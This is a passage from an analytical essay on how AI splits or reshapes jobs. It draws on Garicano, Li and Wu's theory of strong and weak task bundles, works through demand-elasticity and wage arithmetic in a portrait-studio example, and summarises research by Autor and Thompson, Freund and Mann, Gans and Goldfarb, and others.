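The lawyer's tasks may be easier to separate than the example suggests. She needs to know the case when she argues it in court, but she might be able to learn it without doing all of the preparation. In England, solicitors have traditionally prepared cases for barristers to argue. The barrister still has to master the file, but reading a well-organised file takes less time than compiling one. AI could likewise find the relevant cases and draft a summary, and the lawyer could study them. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor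 at Stanford, expects something similar. He told Axios (*AI Threatens Big Law’s Talent Pipeline*, 2026) that the lawyer of the future will be a "symphony conductor" who combines AI outputs, data and legal scenarios.

One reply is that people learn things from preparing a case that they would not learn from reading the result. A lawyer who drafted an argument and then abandoned it knows why it fails and will be ready if the judge raises it, while the finished file may not include it. This seems right to me, but it is a reason for her to do only the part of the preparation that teaches her something.

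 Finding precedents or formatting exhibits probably teaches her much less.

Other legal work has weaker spillovers. Garicano told Mounk that AI can already do a transactions lawyer's whole task of drafting, checking and verifying contracts, if the firm gives it access to its past contracts. A house purchase doesn't involve cross-examining witnesses, but someone may still have to negotiate the terms, and would do it better after thinking them through.

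A recruiter who stops reading résumés may also lose more than Karma's friend has noticed. Recruiters learn what good candidates look like and what they expect to earn by reading thousands of résumés. The friend already has this knowledge, but a new recruiter who never reads résumés may not acquire it. This spillover takes years to build up, so its loss will not show in the work of an experienced recruiter who stopped last spring. But recruiters may now learn less from résumés than they used to. In The Atlantic's *AI Has Ruined the Job Market* (2026), Ken Schumacher, who used to assess applicants for a technology company, complains that everyone now uses AI to write their résumés.

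It also matters which task benefits from the other. The trial lawyer's preparation improves her work in court, so if AI prepares the case, she has to find another way to learn it. In the portrait studio, the photographer's conversation with the family improves the retouching. If AI does the retouching, it needs what the photographer learned from the family, which the photographer may be able to write down. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen the job when running the machine requires the operator's knowledge of the work.

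Some of that knowledge stays with people because they want to keep it. Garicano told Mounk that what employees know about their colleagues and workplace gives them power, and that they won't happily share it with AI. Employers want it shared, and Engstrom says that law firms are racing to extract their lawyers' knowledge and build it into AI systems. How hard it is to separate tasks therefore depends partly on whether workers cooperate, and they have little reason to if the result is a narrower job.

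### Joint measurement and liability

When two people lift a heavy crate into a truck, nobody can tell from the crate how much each person lifted. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz used this kind of example in 1972 to explain why firms exist. If an employer can't link pay to each person's contribution, everyone has a reason to slack off. Their solution was for someone to monitor the team and keep whatever money is left after paying the others, which gives the monitor a reason to watch closely.

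Garicano applies the idea to work that AI drafts and a person signs. He asks who is legally responsible if the final product goes wrong. Banks, regulators, boards and clients need someone to blame. An employer can avoid a dispute over responsibility by giving the whole job to one person, who may use AI but has to answer for the result.

This argument combines the problem of measuring whether the draft or the check caused a mistake with the question of who is liable for it. Legislators can settle liability without identifying the cause, by making whoever signs a document responsible for all of it. Such a rule ensures that a person signs, but that person doesn't have to do the rest of the work. AI could write all the drafts, with far fewer people employed to approve them.

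Garicano seems to think that responsibility is not enough to hold a job's tasks together. In William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, an interview from July 2026, the host suggested that what remains of a messy job is whatever AI can't take on, such as a doctor's responsibility. Garicano answered that the bundle itself may persist, because removing the automatable task can do more harm, through lost context, synergies and spillovers, than leaving it in place. Liability then strengthens a bundle only if a person must do much of the work to sign for it safely.

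That could well happen when work is hard to check. In the same interview, Garicano describes an analysis that used to take 20 hours. AI now produces an answer in half an hour, but the person doesn't know where it came from and might need another 19 hours to verify it, which would save only half an hour overall. People are therefore tempted to submit work that is 80% or 90% finished, and an employer who sees only the document may not notice. This resembles the problem Alchian and Demsetz described, except that only the human can slack off.

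The temptation exists whether an outside service supplies the draft or the worker produces it with an AI tool, so it isn't automatically a reason to keep the job whole. The reason to keep it whole is that someone who has worked through the material can check a draft faster and more reliably. But that is a spillover from one task to another, so liability may hold a job together largely because of spillovers.

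AI could make contributions easier to measure. An employer can test a program on a thousand old cases, which would be impractical with a human colleague, and can record every sentence it writes. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory paper on accountability for AI agents, suggests why this may not be enough. An autonomous system's output may be right on one run and wrong on another, so a useful record has to include its instructions, the tools it used and the choices it made. The paper also argues that some tasks can go to outside suppliers because the work is cheap to verify and responsibility for it can transfer. A bookkeeping service might meet both conditions. For a legal opinion, a good record of how the AI reached its answer would help with verification, but the client would still need somebody to accept responsibility.

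### Whether these are the same kind of cost

The reason splitting a job is expensive doesn't matter to an employer deciding whether to split it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* illustrates this with a simple model, in which a worker who does several tasks needs the skills for all of them and is paid for those skills during every hour of work. A job's wage bill is therefore its total skill cost multiplied by its total time. If two tasks each have a skill cost of 1 and take one unit of time, two specialists cost 1 + 1 = 2, whereas one person doing both costs 2 × 2 = 4. The firm should hire specialists unless the hand-off costs more than 2. In the paper's own three-task example, the firm hires a specialist for each task when hand-offs are free, and combines the first two tasks once it has to pay for hand-offs.

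Becker and Murphy's coordination cost is just as broad. It includes shirking, poor communication and the risk that one specialist exploits another's dependence. They say it also depends on whether workers trust each other, contracts are enforceable and governments maintain stable laws. Garicano, Li and Wu can therefore reasonably treat the unbundling cost as one number when they model an employer's choice.

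Forecasting depends heavily on why the tasks are hard to separate. Without legal liability, the Hangzhou firm would still annoy its customers by passing them back and forth, and a trial lawyer who hadn't learned the case would still lose, because these problems arise in producing the service. Liability, however, depends partly on rules that governments can change. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire the legal standing to make decisions for an organisation, though the institutions that give people this standing took centuries to build. A commenter on the essay at Silicon Continent objected that such institutions are "a policy artifact, not a law of nature", and that some are already changing.

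A new law can weaken or strengthen a bundle across a whole occupation at once, whereas learning to manage hand-offs usually happens one firm at a time. Because laws differ, the same job could also be a strong bundle in one country and a weak one in another. Garicano told Mounk that lawyers have a lot of regulatory protection and that clients have to use a lawyer in many situations. Such a rule keeps people employed even if AI could do the work just as well, and clients pay for it.

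Liability reflects losses that would occur under any set of legal rules. If a company collapses after a bad audit, its lenders lose money, and the law only decides who has to compensate them. An employer who splits a job and gets worse audits increases these losses, even if somebody else bears them.

Garicano's list has also varied. In the Princeton talk summarised by Markus' Academy, he kept spillovers and joint measurement but replaced unpredictable demand with the need to synchronise actions. The two overlap, but synchronisation can matter even when demand is steady. In Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice*, he describes the head of engineering at a factory, who decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and how to arrange them. Those decisions have to fit together even if the factory gets the same order every week. Tasks may also be hard to separate for reasons on neither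 list.

### Recognising a strong bundle in advance

If the only evidence that a job is a strong bundle is that people still do it, the theory can't be wrong, because any job that survives will be counted as strong and any job that shrinks as weak. This doesn't affect the mathematics. Noahpinion notes that the three economists assume the tasks in some jobs are strongly bundled, and a theorist can assume this and work out what follows. The reasoning becomes circular when someone explains an occupation's history by calling it a strong bundle. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the cost of separating the tasks without using employment outcomes.

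Researchers can measure some of what makes tasks hard to separate before AI arrives. Call centres can record how often agents transfer customers, and how often a call turns out to be about something other than the customer's first request. Laws, professional rules and insurance contracts show who has to sign and who pays for mistakes. Spillovers are harder to measure, because people who do both tasks may simply be more able than those who do one. A researcher could compare the results of lawyers who prepared their own cases with those of lawyers who took over a case at short notice because a colleague fell ill.

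Existing divisions of labour can also suggest which tasks are hard to separate. The Financial Times passage from That AI Thing treats the jobs of contractors and junior developers as weak bundles, and employers could already give that work to someone else before AI could write code. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* records which tasks clients requested together before generative AI.

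These clues can mislead because handing work to AI differs from handing it to a person. AI is available at any hour and responds quickly, which makes some hand-offs easier. It also can't take the blame, which may make others harder. Employers also sometimes combine tasks out of habit. A reader commenting at Agglomerations, the Economic Innovation Group's newsletter, similarly says that the boundaries between tasks come from how people organise work and are not intrinsic to the activity. If so, when one person has always done two tasks, we can conclude only that nobody found it worthwhile to split them under the old arrangements.

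People who use the concept don't always agree on how to classify a job. The Financial Times counts senior developers as a strong bundle. Karma puts experienced developers among the weak bundles, with the recruiter, because they can leave basic coding to AI and still do the design work. Both classifications are plausible, and they may differ because the first concerns all of a senior developer's coding and the second only the basics. But a forecaster would have to choose one before knowing what happens to employment.

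According to Markus' Academy, Garicano acknowledges that there is little good research on which bundles will survive. A fair test would compare occupations whose tasks are similarly exposed to AI. Using only information from before employers adopted AI, researchers would rate each occupation on how predictable its demand is, how much its tasks improve one another and how easily responsibility can transfer. They would publish the ratings, then track which jobs employers split. If employers split jobs at the same rate regardless of their ratings, these traits would not be what holds jobs together.

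## What happens to employment and pay when a job narrows

A photographer who hands the retouching to AI gets through more sessions in a day, so each one costs less to provide. If studios compete, the price falls too, and people buy more portraits. Photographers gain work if the extra sessions take more time than AI saves, and lose work if they take less.

Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. A 10% price cut raises purchases by about 5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by more than 20% if it is 2.

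### Employment in the two studios

Before AI, both kinds of portrait session took two hours of a photographer's time and cost 2. A staff portrait, the weak bundle, now takes one hour and costs 1.3. A family portrait, the strong bundle, takes an hour and a half and costs 1.5. Suppose that the wage stays at 1 per hour, that the price equals the cost, and that the elasticity, e, is the same at every price. Photographers' total hours, as a multiple of their hours before AI, are then

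(hours per session ÷ 2) × (price ÷ 2)^(−e).

The left-hand part measures how much less time a session takes, and the right-hand part measures how many more sessions people buy. For staff portraits with an elasticity of 1, the result is 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77, so the studio sells 54% more sessions but needs 23% fewer hours.

| Demand elasticity | Staff portraits (weak bundle) | Family portraits (strong bundle) |
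|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.78 |

Employment stays the same for staff photographers at an elasticity of about 1.6, and for family photographers at exactly 1. So the usual summary of the theory, that weak bundles lose jobs and strong bundles keep them, is right only for elasticities between 1 and 1.6.

When the elasticity of demand is below 1, family photographers lose work too. They still do both tasks, but each session takes 25% less time, so the studio needs fewer of them unless families buy a lot more portraits. Garicano and colleagues mention the demand condition only for weak bundles, which could suggest that strong bundles don't need one. They write that in strong bundles AI "improves performance inside the job", which might mean better portraits rather than quicker ones. If AI only raised quality, a session would take as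 long as before and nobody would lose work, however inelastic the demand.

When the price elasticity of demand is above about 2.8, staff portraits provide more work than family portraits. Splitting the job lowers the price of a staff portrait to 1.3, and customers this sensitive to price buy so many more portraits that the extra sessions outweigh the time saved on each. The family studio can't lower its price below 1.5, so the cost of separating the tasks limits its growth.

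Imas gives the standard rule that higher productivity creates jobs when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and destroys them when it is below 1. In his example, a firm has ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten, and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

The family portraits follow this rule exactly, but the staff portraits don't. Splitting the job halves the time per session but lowers the price by only 35%, because 0.3 of the 1.3 that customers pay goes to the software and the hand-off. With an elasticity of 1, demand would therefore grow too little to keep everyone in work. Garicano and colleagues write that jobs disappear once demand is "sufficiently inelastic", which could therefore include demand that economists would ordinarily call elastic.

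### The share that goes to photographers

Photographers get 1 of every 1.3 that customers pay for a staff portrait, or 77%. Another 15% goes to the software, and the remaining 8% covers the cost of splitting the job. Family photographers still get 100%, as both groups did before AI. This agrees with Garicano, Li and Wu's claim that bundling protects workers' share of what customers spend.

The smaller share for labour that Garicano predicts in his Silicon Continent essay need not mean lower wages. The staff photographer earned 1 an hour before AI and still does. With an elasticity of 2, staff photographers as a group have a smaller share of revenue but 18% more work.

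The share also explains some of the employment figures. When the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same total on portraits at any price. If photographers get 77% of that unchanged total and their wage is fixed, they work 77% of their former hours.

### How far the results depend on the example

The break-even elasticity of 1.6 depends on how much of the price goes to something other than labour. It would be 1 if the software and the split were both free. Some of the splitting cost may be wages. If all 0.1 of it pays someone for six minutes of checking, each staff portrait provides 1.1 hours of work. The break-even elasticity then falls to 1.4, workers' share rises to 85%, and staff portraits overtake family portraits in employment at an elasticity of 2.2 instead of 2.8.

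The round numbers for family portraits come from assuming that the AI that assists photographers is free. If a licence cost 0.1 per session, the price would be 1.6, photographers would get 94% of it, and demand would need an elasticity of about 1.3 for them to keep all their work.

The assumption that price equals cost matters more than either of these. A studio with no competitors nearby might keep charging 2. It would then sell no more portraits than before, whatever the elasticity, and it would cut photographers' hours by half for staff portraits and by a quarter for family portraits. Photographers' share of revenue would fall to 50% and 75%, respectively. So a strong bundle protects workers' share much less when the employer can keep the savings.

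The comparison also assumes the same elasticity of demand for both studios, though their customers differ. A company may want only one portrait of each employee, while a family might come back every year if the price were lower. These differences could easily affect employment more than the strength of the bundle does.

As long as prices follow costs, any spending on software or on splitting the job raises the elasticity of demand needed to keep everyone in work, whatever numbers are used. The exact thresholds depend on those numbers, so they shouldn't be applied to a real occupation.

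### How demand changes as prices fall

Demand for most things responds less to price cuts once people have enough of them, although assuming a constant elasticity makes the arithmetic easier. A company might respond to the first price cut by updating its portraits every two years instead of every five. After several more cuts, it has all the portraits it wants, and another cut hardly increases sales.

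In Noahpinion's reading of the paper, weakly bundled jobs start to decline at that point. Employment in a weak bundle could therefore grow for some years and then shrink, even if its tasks stayed equally easy to separate. A forecaster who saw the growth might wrongly classify the job as a strong bundle.

Garicano gave Mounk the example of farming, which became far more productive and then employed far fewer people, because "people's stomachs didn't grow". He contrasted farming with coal. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as engines became more efficient, because cheaper power had many new uses. Garicano expects demand for health care and energy to grow in the same way, and suggests that people might have whole-body scans every few months if scans were cheap enough. This is a plausible guess, but he gave Mounk no estimate of how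 much demand would rise as prices fell.

He is more cautious about tasks that AI does almost entirely by itself. In his William Blair interview, he says demand would have to grow enormously to keep people employed. Suppose a shop sells only retouching, and its staff go from spending an hour on each picture to spending three minutes checking the software's work. The shop would need twenty times as many orders to keep the same number of people busy. If the software costs 20% of the original price and the checking 5%, the price falls by three quarters, and sales would grow twentyfold only if the elasticity of demand were about 2.2.

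### The number of tasks in a job

Imas combines demand with the number of tasks in a job, which he calls its dimensionality. The more tasks a job has, the less demand matters when AI takes over one of them, because the price changes less. Suppose a wedding photographer's job has ten tasks of one hour each, and AI takes over one at the same cost as in the staff portraits, 0.2 for the software and 0.1 for the split. The price falls from 10 to 9.3, and the photographer's time falls from ten hours to nine. With an elasticity of 0.5, photographers keep 93% of their work, compared with 62% in the two-task job. With an elasticity of 2, their work grows by 4%, compared with 18%.

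Employers also have more reason to invest in automating jobs with few tasks, so Imas concludes that people should worry more about truck drivers and warehouse workers. About three million Americans drive trucks for a living, and long-haul driving consists largely of one task. Management consultants get higher exposure scores than drivers, even though their job has seven or eight tasks, including talking to clients.

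One of Imas's readers commented that, because of the same incentive, workers in many-task jobs get little warning that they will be replaced. Employers have no strong reason to invest in replacing such a worker until other firms have developed AI for most of the tasks. When only one or two tasks are left to automate, the incentive suddenly becomes large. The worker might become more valuable every year until then.

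Counting a job's tasks can't replace measuring how hard they are to separate. A job with eight easily separated tasks could lose four in a year, while a job with two inseparable tasks keeps both. Imas's argument is strongest for a job like long-haul driving, where one task takes up nearly all the working time.

### When wages can change

So far the photographer's wage has stayed at 1 an hour, as it would if photographers could easily switch between photography and other work that paid the same. Garicano expects wages to fall when jobs narrow. According to Markus' Academy, he argued at Princeton that once AI has taken enough tasks, more people can do what remains, and workers lose their "rents". Rents are the part of workers' pay above what they could earn elsewhere, and they usually last only while few people can do the job.

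Coy adds in his account of the same talk that wages fall when AI takes over the part of the job that used to require expertise.

Suppose that retouching takes years to learn, but almost anyone can take a staff portrait against a grey background. Photographers earn 1 an hour, and people without training earn 0.6. Once software does the retouching, untrained people can do the rest of the job, and their competition cuts the wage by 40%, to 0.6. A session now costs 0.9, including the software and the cost of splitting the job. With a demand elasticity of 1, total hours rise by 11%, so the job employs more people. The trained photographers lose their rents, and the newcomers earn about what they would have earned anyway.

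The lower wage gives employers another reason to split jobs. At a wage of 1, the staff studio would accept a splitting cost of up to 0.3. If splitting also lets it hire someone at 0.6 to take the pictures, it saves another 0.4 and would accept a cost of up to 0.7. A bundle can therefore break because part of the job needs less skill than the rest, even if the software saves little.

Suppose instead that photographing is the hard part and anyone could learn the retouching. Software that does the retouching doesn't help an untrained person take the photographs, so the number of qualified photographers doesn't grow, but each can now do twice as many sessions. If they all stay in the trade and work the same hours, the price has to fall until customers buy twice as many portraits. With an elasticity of 2, the price settles at 1.41, which leaves the photographer 1.11 an hour after paying for software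 and splitting, a rise of 11%. With an elasticity of 1, the price drops to 1 and the photographer is left with 0.70, a fall of 30%. Pay can therefore fall even when expertise keeps newcomers out, because the existing photographers supply more portraits.

When a job narrows, pay depends on how many people can do the remaining work as well as on how much of it customers want. Mounk made the same point to Garicano with the example of a job that needs a thousand workers but that a million people can do. A worker who asked for more money could expect to be replaced by one of the 999,000 people without the job.

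### Clerks and computers

Computers narrowed many jobs long before generative AI, and MIT researchers Autor and Thompson used this to study what happens to pay. In *Expertise*, they argue that pay rises when automation removes an occupation's less expert tasks and falls when it removes the more expert ones.

In their model, a person can do any task that requires no more expertise than they have. Everyone in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines can't, so the remaining task that requires the most expertise determines who can enter. For automation, every job in the model is a weak bundle, even though this rule makes it look like a strong one, because a machine can take over any task it is able to do at no separation cost. The model is therefore a useful guide to what happens after a job narrows.

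As automation advances from simpler to more expert tasks, an occupation's wage at first rises, because machines do the supporting work and people produce more. The wage can keep rising until automation reaches the occupation's most expert task. Anyone can then do what remains, so the wage drops abruptly to what an unskilled worker earns, and employment jumps at the same time.

Their main example compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both occupations. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and were left with more problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost some of their more specialised work, such as flagging items priced below the government support price, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking shelves. Autor and Thompson (2026) summarise what happened to employment and pay in *Beyond Job Displacement*. I have put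 their percentages beside the underlying figures from *Expertise*, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| | Hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 | Change | Employment, 1980 to 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 | +39% | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 | −13% | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | +175% |

To see whether this pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018 and identified which tasks had been removed, kept or added. They scored a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words, such as "luminance", which is almost a thousand times less common than "color". Relative to other occupations, those that lost inexpert tasks tended to rise in pay and shrink in employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to fall in pay and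 grow in employment.

They also looked at the number of tasks separately from the expertise those tasks required. Occupations that gained tasks overall had faster wage growth, but wages did not fall in those that lost tasks. This counts against the idea that a narrower job is automatically worse paid. But in a separate analysis of routine work, occupations with more routine tasks to lose did worse on pay, even after allowing for changes in expertise.

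The word-based measure is clever but rough. Dental assistants score as more expert than computer scientists, and executives score too low because their official task descriptions use vague phrases like "prepare plans". Autor and Thompson expect such errors to matter less for changes within an occupation than for comparisons between occupations. That seems reasonable, since a description that was vague in 1977 was probably still vague in 2018.

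Demand is a bigger problem for interpreting what happened to the clerks. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above 1, which rules out the case where photographers flood their own market. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might have fallen because employers needed only so much accounting, rather than because fewer people were qualified. Weak demand alone would not explain why pay rose by 39%, but it might if the least skilled clerks left first, because average pay would then rise even if no clerk got a raise.

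### Workers with different skills

Following individuals instead of occupational averages avoids that problem, and Freund and Mann try to do so for generative AI. In their model, a worker's pay depends on their skill at each task, weighted by the time the job devotes to it. When AI takes over a task, the worker spreads the freed time over the other tasks in proportion. If a job is 20% task A, 40% task B, 10% task C and 30% task D, automating A changes the others to 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. The effect of this change on the logarithm of the worker's wage is

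share of time on the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task).

Two photographers each spend half their time retouching. One is 50% more productive than average at photographing and average at retouching, and the other is the reverse. They earn the same before AI. When software takes over retouching, only their skill at photographing still matters, which raises the first photographer's pay by 22% and cuts the second's by 18%. The model also includes effects from higher productivity, displacement and changing prices, which are the same for everyone in the occupation.

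Freund and Mann can't observe people's skill at each task directly, so they infer it. They group about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 types and use a language model to generate time diaries showing how much of each type an occupation involves. They find the distribution of skills that best explains the jobs and wages of people in a US survey that has followed the same group since 1979. For example, someone who earns well in several occupations that involve a lot of negotiating is probably a good negotiator. As a check, they show that their model reproduces the rise in the value of social skills during earlier computerisation.

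The estimates for AI assume that language models automate a fraction of each type of task, equal to the share that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. Workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, because they can concentrate on what they do best. Those in highly exposed occupations lose on average, because AI takes over the tasks they do best, and they had often chosen the occupation because they were good at those tasks.

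Outcomes vary widely around the averages. The biggest gains and the biggest losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose often can't escape the loss by changing jobs, because the other jobs that would suit them rely on the same devalued skills. People who move into highly exposed occupations tend to gain, because the changed job fits them better than the old one did. Narrowing can therefore attract newcomers, as Garicano says, and leave them better paid than before.

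Overall, analytical skills become less valuable, while social skills and skilled manual work become more so. Low earners gain somewhat more than high earners, but the average effect is at most a few per cent at any wage level.

These results are projections from a scenario based on the outdated 2023 ratings. Newer ratings should move more occupations from the moderate range, where workers gain in Freund and Mann's results, to the high range, where they lose. But the model also assumes that a task is automated in every occupation at once and can be separated from the rest of the job at no cost. If many jobs are strong bundles, fewer people's work would change in this way, and both the gains and the losses would be smaller.

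### Whether narrower jobs pay less

The two-task model doesn't imply that AI lowers pay when it splits a job, because a low splitting cost doesn't show which task requires expertise. If AI takes the easy part, the remaining work may pay more per hour than the old job did, as happened for accounting clerks and for the travel agents who remained after online booking spread. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a job's wage follows its most expert task, as long as the market price of expertise doesn't change.

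Pay falls if AI takes over the part of a job that kept other people out and no other barrier replaces it. Garicano accepts this in the William Blair interview, saying that a nurse isn't necessarily better off if AI does the diagnosing, because pay would drop if everybody could become a nurse. Nurses would do well if demand for nursing grew and something still limited entry, such as a licence or the skill of looking after frightened patients. The short version of his argument, that shells of jobs remain and rents collapse, omits these conditions.

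AI may meet the pessimist's condition more often than older computers did. Software in the 1980s mostly took over routine procedures, which in some occupations were the easy part. Language models can draft contracts and analyse data, which are often the tasks that people trained for. Freund and Mann's finding that analytical skills lose value also supports this view. But the remaining work may need a different skill that is just as scarce, so we still can't tell what will happen to pay in a particular job.

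Freelance work offers a little evidence on what the separate pieces of a job pay. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* cites earlier research by Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, which found that small, separate jobs done with AI were becoming more common but less well paid. The paper's own data show that clients post budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same category and month. Posted budgets are a poor measure of pay because bigger projects take longer, but clients also post higher hourly rates for AI-related work. Both findings fit the idea that narrow pieces of work earn less than broad ones. They don't show that anybody's pay fell because AI narrowed their job, since different freelancers may be doing the two kinds of work.

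Pay can also fall in a job that doesn't narrow. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) study work where an employer can't specify effort in a contract and has to pay extra to encourage it. (Li also co-wrote the bundle paper.) AI makes all effort easier, especially the effort needed for a satisfactory result. A worker who can get a decent result with little effort needs a bigger reward to aim for an excellent one, and the employer may decide that excellence is no longer worth the money. It then replaces a demanding, well-paid job with an undemanding, badly paid one. The family photographer could keep both tasks, with no one else able to do them as well, and still earn less because the studio has settled for portraits that are good enough.

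## Other models of how AI redraws jobs

In the two-task model, a job either narrows or stays whole. But employers can also widen a job by adding tasks that other workers used to do. Several other theories allow for this, or give reasons why a narrower job may be better. They start from different ideas about what connects the tasks in a job.

### Doing fewer tasks better

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory of production to a worker who can hand some tasks to AI. In Kremer's theory, a product requires many tasks, and doing one of them badly lowers the value of all the others. He named the theory after the rubber seal that failed in the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

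Imas sets out the mathematics. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds a to its quality. The value of the output is all the qualities multiplied together, or (ah/n)^n. If AI does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the remaining tasks, and the value becomes

θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k).

When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. It means AI can raise the value of the output even if it does its tasks worse than the worker did. If AI takes over k of n tasks, its quality only has to exceed the worker's old quality multiplied by ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k). For example, if a wedding photographer with five tasks hands over the retouching, AI needs to be only 41% as good at it as the photographer was.

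That threshold is so low because the model assumes quality rises in proportion to time. A photographer with twice as long for the shoot probably won't take pictures twice as good, and the ceremony won't last any longer.

Suppose that AI does every task exactly as well as the photographer used to, and that the photographer's work was worth 1 before AI.

| Tasks AI does | Value of the output |
|---|---|
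| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 |

Automating the second task adds more value than automating the first (2.19 compared with 1.44). If each automated task cost the studio 1.7, it would lose money automating one task and make money automating two. This illustrates Gans and Goldfarb's result that firms may have to adopt AI for several tasks at once, even if the technology improves smoothly. Automating one task is worth more here because the photographer will do the others better, not because the tasks share a hand-off, as the album and the retouching did in the earlier example.

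Automating the fourth task lowers the value. By then the photographer has so much time for the last two tasks that each is 2.5 times as good as before, and handing one of them to AI would return it to its old quality. The more tasks AI takes over, the better it has to be at the next one for automating it to raise the value.

Labour income can rise in this model because the photographer's remaining work is worth more. Gans cautions in EIG's essay that pay becomes harder to predict once AI could credibly do the whole job. The worker then contributes more, but the employer also has a better alternative to the worker.

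The O-ring model differs from Garicano, Li and Wu's in what happens to the time AI saves. The portrait photographer used it to complete more sessions, so employment depended on whether customers wanted more portraits. The wedding photographer in the O-ring model uses it to do better work on the same wedding. If couples value the improvement, the studio needs as many photographers as before, even if the number of weddings stays the same. If they were already happy with their pictures, the studio will probably book more weddings per photographer instead, and employment will again depend on demand.

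The O-ring model also has no unbundling cost, so an employer who automates a task pays only for the AI. Every job in the model is therefore a weak bundle, yet workers may still benefit from AI. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks are complements. Garicano, Li and Wu also criticise exposure scores, but their reason is that some tasks will stay with the worker.

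*Automation Enables Specialization*, a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, gives some support to the focus mechanism. Cashiers usually scan the shopping and collect the payment, and those in the experiment took longer over payments when they scanned faster. When automation removed one of the tasks, they put more effort into the other. The researchers argue that automation lets people specialise without the coordination costs that Becker and Murphy described. That is plausible at a supermarket till, where a payment machine needs only the total, but less so for the family portraits, where the retouching depends on what the photographer heard.

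*Workflows and Automation*, a theory paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, models people who keep doing some tasks that AI could do because the practice makes them better at related tasks that it can't. In the model, automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because people can then stop practising and use the AI fully. The trial lawyer who reads her own cases might be in this position. If so, her work would look unaffected by AI for some years, even though her exposure was high.

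### When AI does neighbouring steps

Task order makes no difference in the O-ring model, but it is central to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. The paper describes a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If she asks AI to draft the report, she can also ask it to find the data and build the analysis first. These three steps then form a chain, and she checks only the report at the end.

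In this model, AI can do a step without a person checking it only if it also does the next step, whereas in the two-task model it can take over a single task by itself.

The paper gives an example with three steps. AI sometimes fails, so the worker checks each result and asks it to try again until one passes. The time the worker can expect to spend on a step done with AI is therefore the time one check takes, divided by the probability that an attempt succeeds.

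| Step | Time if a person does it | Time for one check | AI's success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

The firm does much better by giving all three steps to AI and checking only the end result than by assigning each step separately. AI gets the whole chain right about 26% of the time (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), so the worker needs about 3.9 checks of 4 each, for a total of 15.6. If the firm took each step separately, it would give the first two to a person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4.

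AI is bad at step 2, and a person could do it in about half the time. Chaining it to step 3 alone would cost 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing the two separately. The firm still gives step 2 to AI because the step lies between the expensive first step and the final check. If a person did step 2, somebody would also have to spend about 25 on step 1.

A person can therefore be better than AI at a task and still lose it. In the model by Garicano and colleagues, the person keeps the work when splitting the job would cost too much, but in the chaining example the person loses a task because interrupting the AI would cost too much. The family photographer lost the whole job to an inferior photo booth for a similar reason.

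This depends heavily on the final check. The example assumes that checking the last step takes 4 however much AI has done beforehand, and that the check catches every earlier mistake, though a report based on the wrong data may read perfectly well. If a reliable check of the chain took more than 9.1, the firm would do better with the original arrangement. The paper acknowledges that longer chains may take longer to check, and argues that adding a step is still worthwhile if the extra checking is less work than doing the step separately, but undetected mistakes are harder to account for.

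The order of the steps also affects whether a firm uses AI at all. In another of the paper's examples, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. A person takes 8 units for each of the first kind and 6 for each of the second. AI succeeds at a step of the first kind 70% of the time and each check takes 6 units, so using AI for one of these steps takes 8.6 on average, slightly more than a person. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are next to each other, one check covers both, and the total for the pair falls from 16 to 12.2.

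Half the steps in each workflow are suitable for AI, so a simple exposure score would be the same for both. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of such measures, concludes that scores will systematically misidentify which jobs are at risk if they treat tasks as independent. It suggests using job postings and workflow studies to add information about how tasks depend on one another.

*Chaining Tasks* also tests the theory against how people use AI. Its five economists combined Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings with data on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. O*NET doesn't list an occupation's tasks in the order people do them, so the economists asked a language model to order them. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement, in which practitioners had recorded 13,482 steps in order.

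In both sources, people used AI for consecutive steps much more often than chance would predict. They were also more likely to use it for a given kind of step when they used it for the neighbouring ones. Where the exposed steps were scattered, they used AI for a smaller share of the work, even after the economists controlled for the number of exposed steps.

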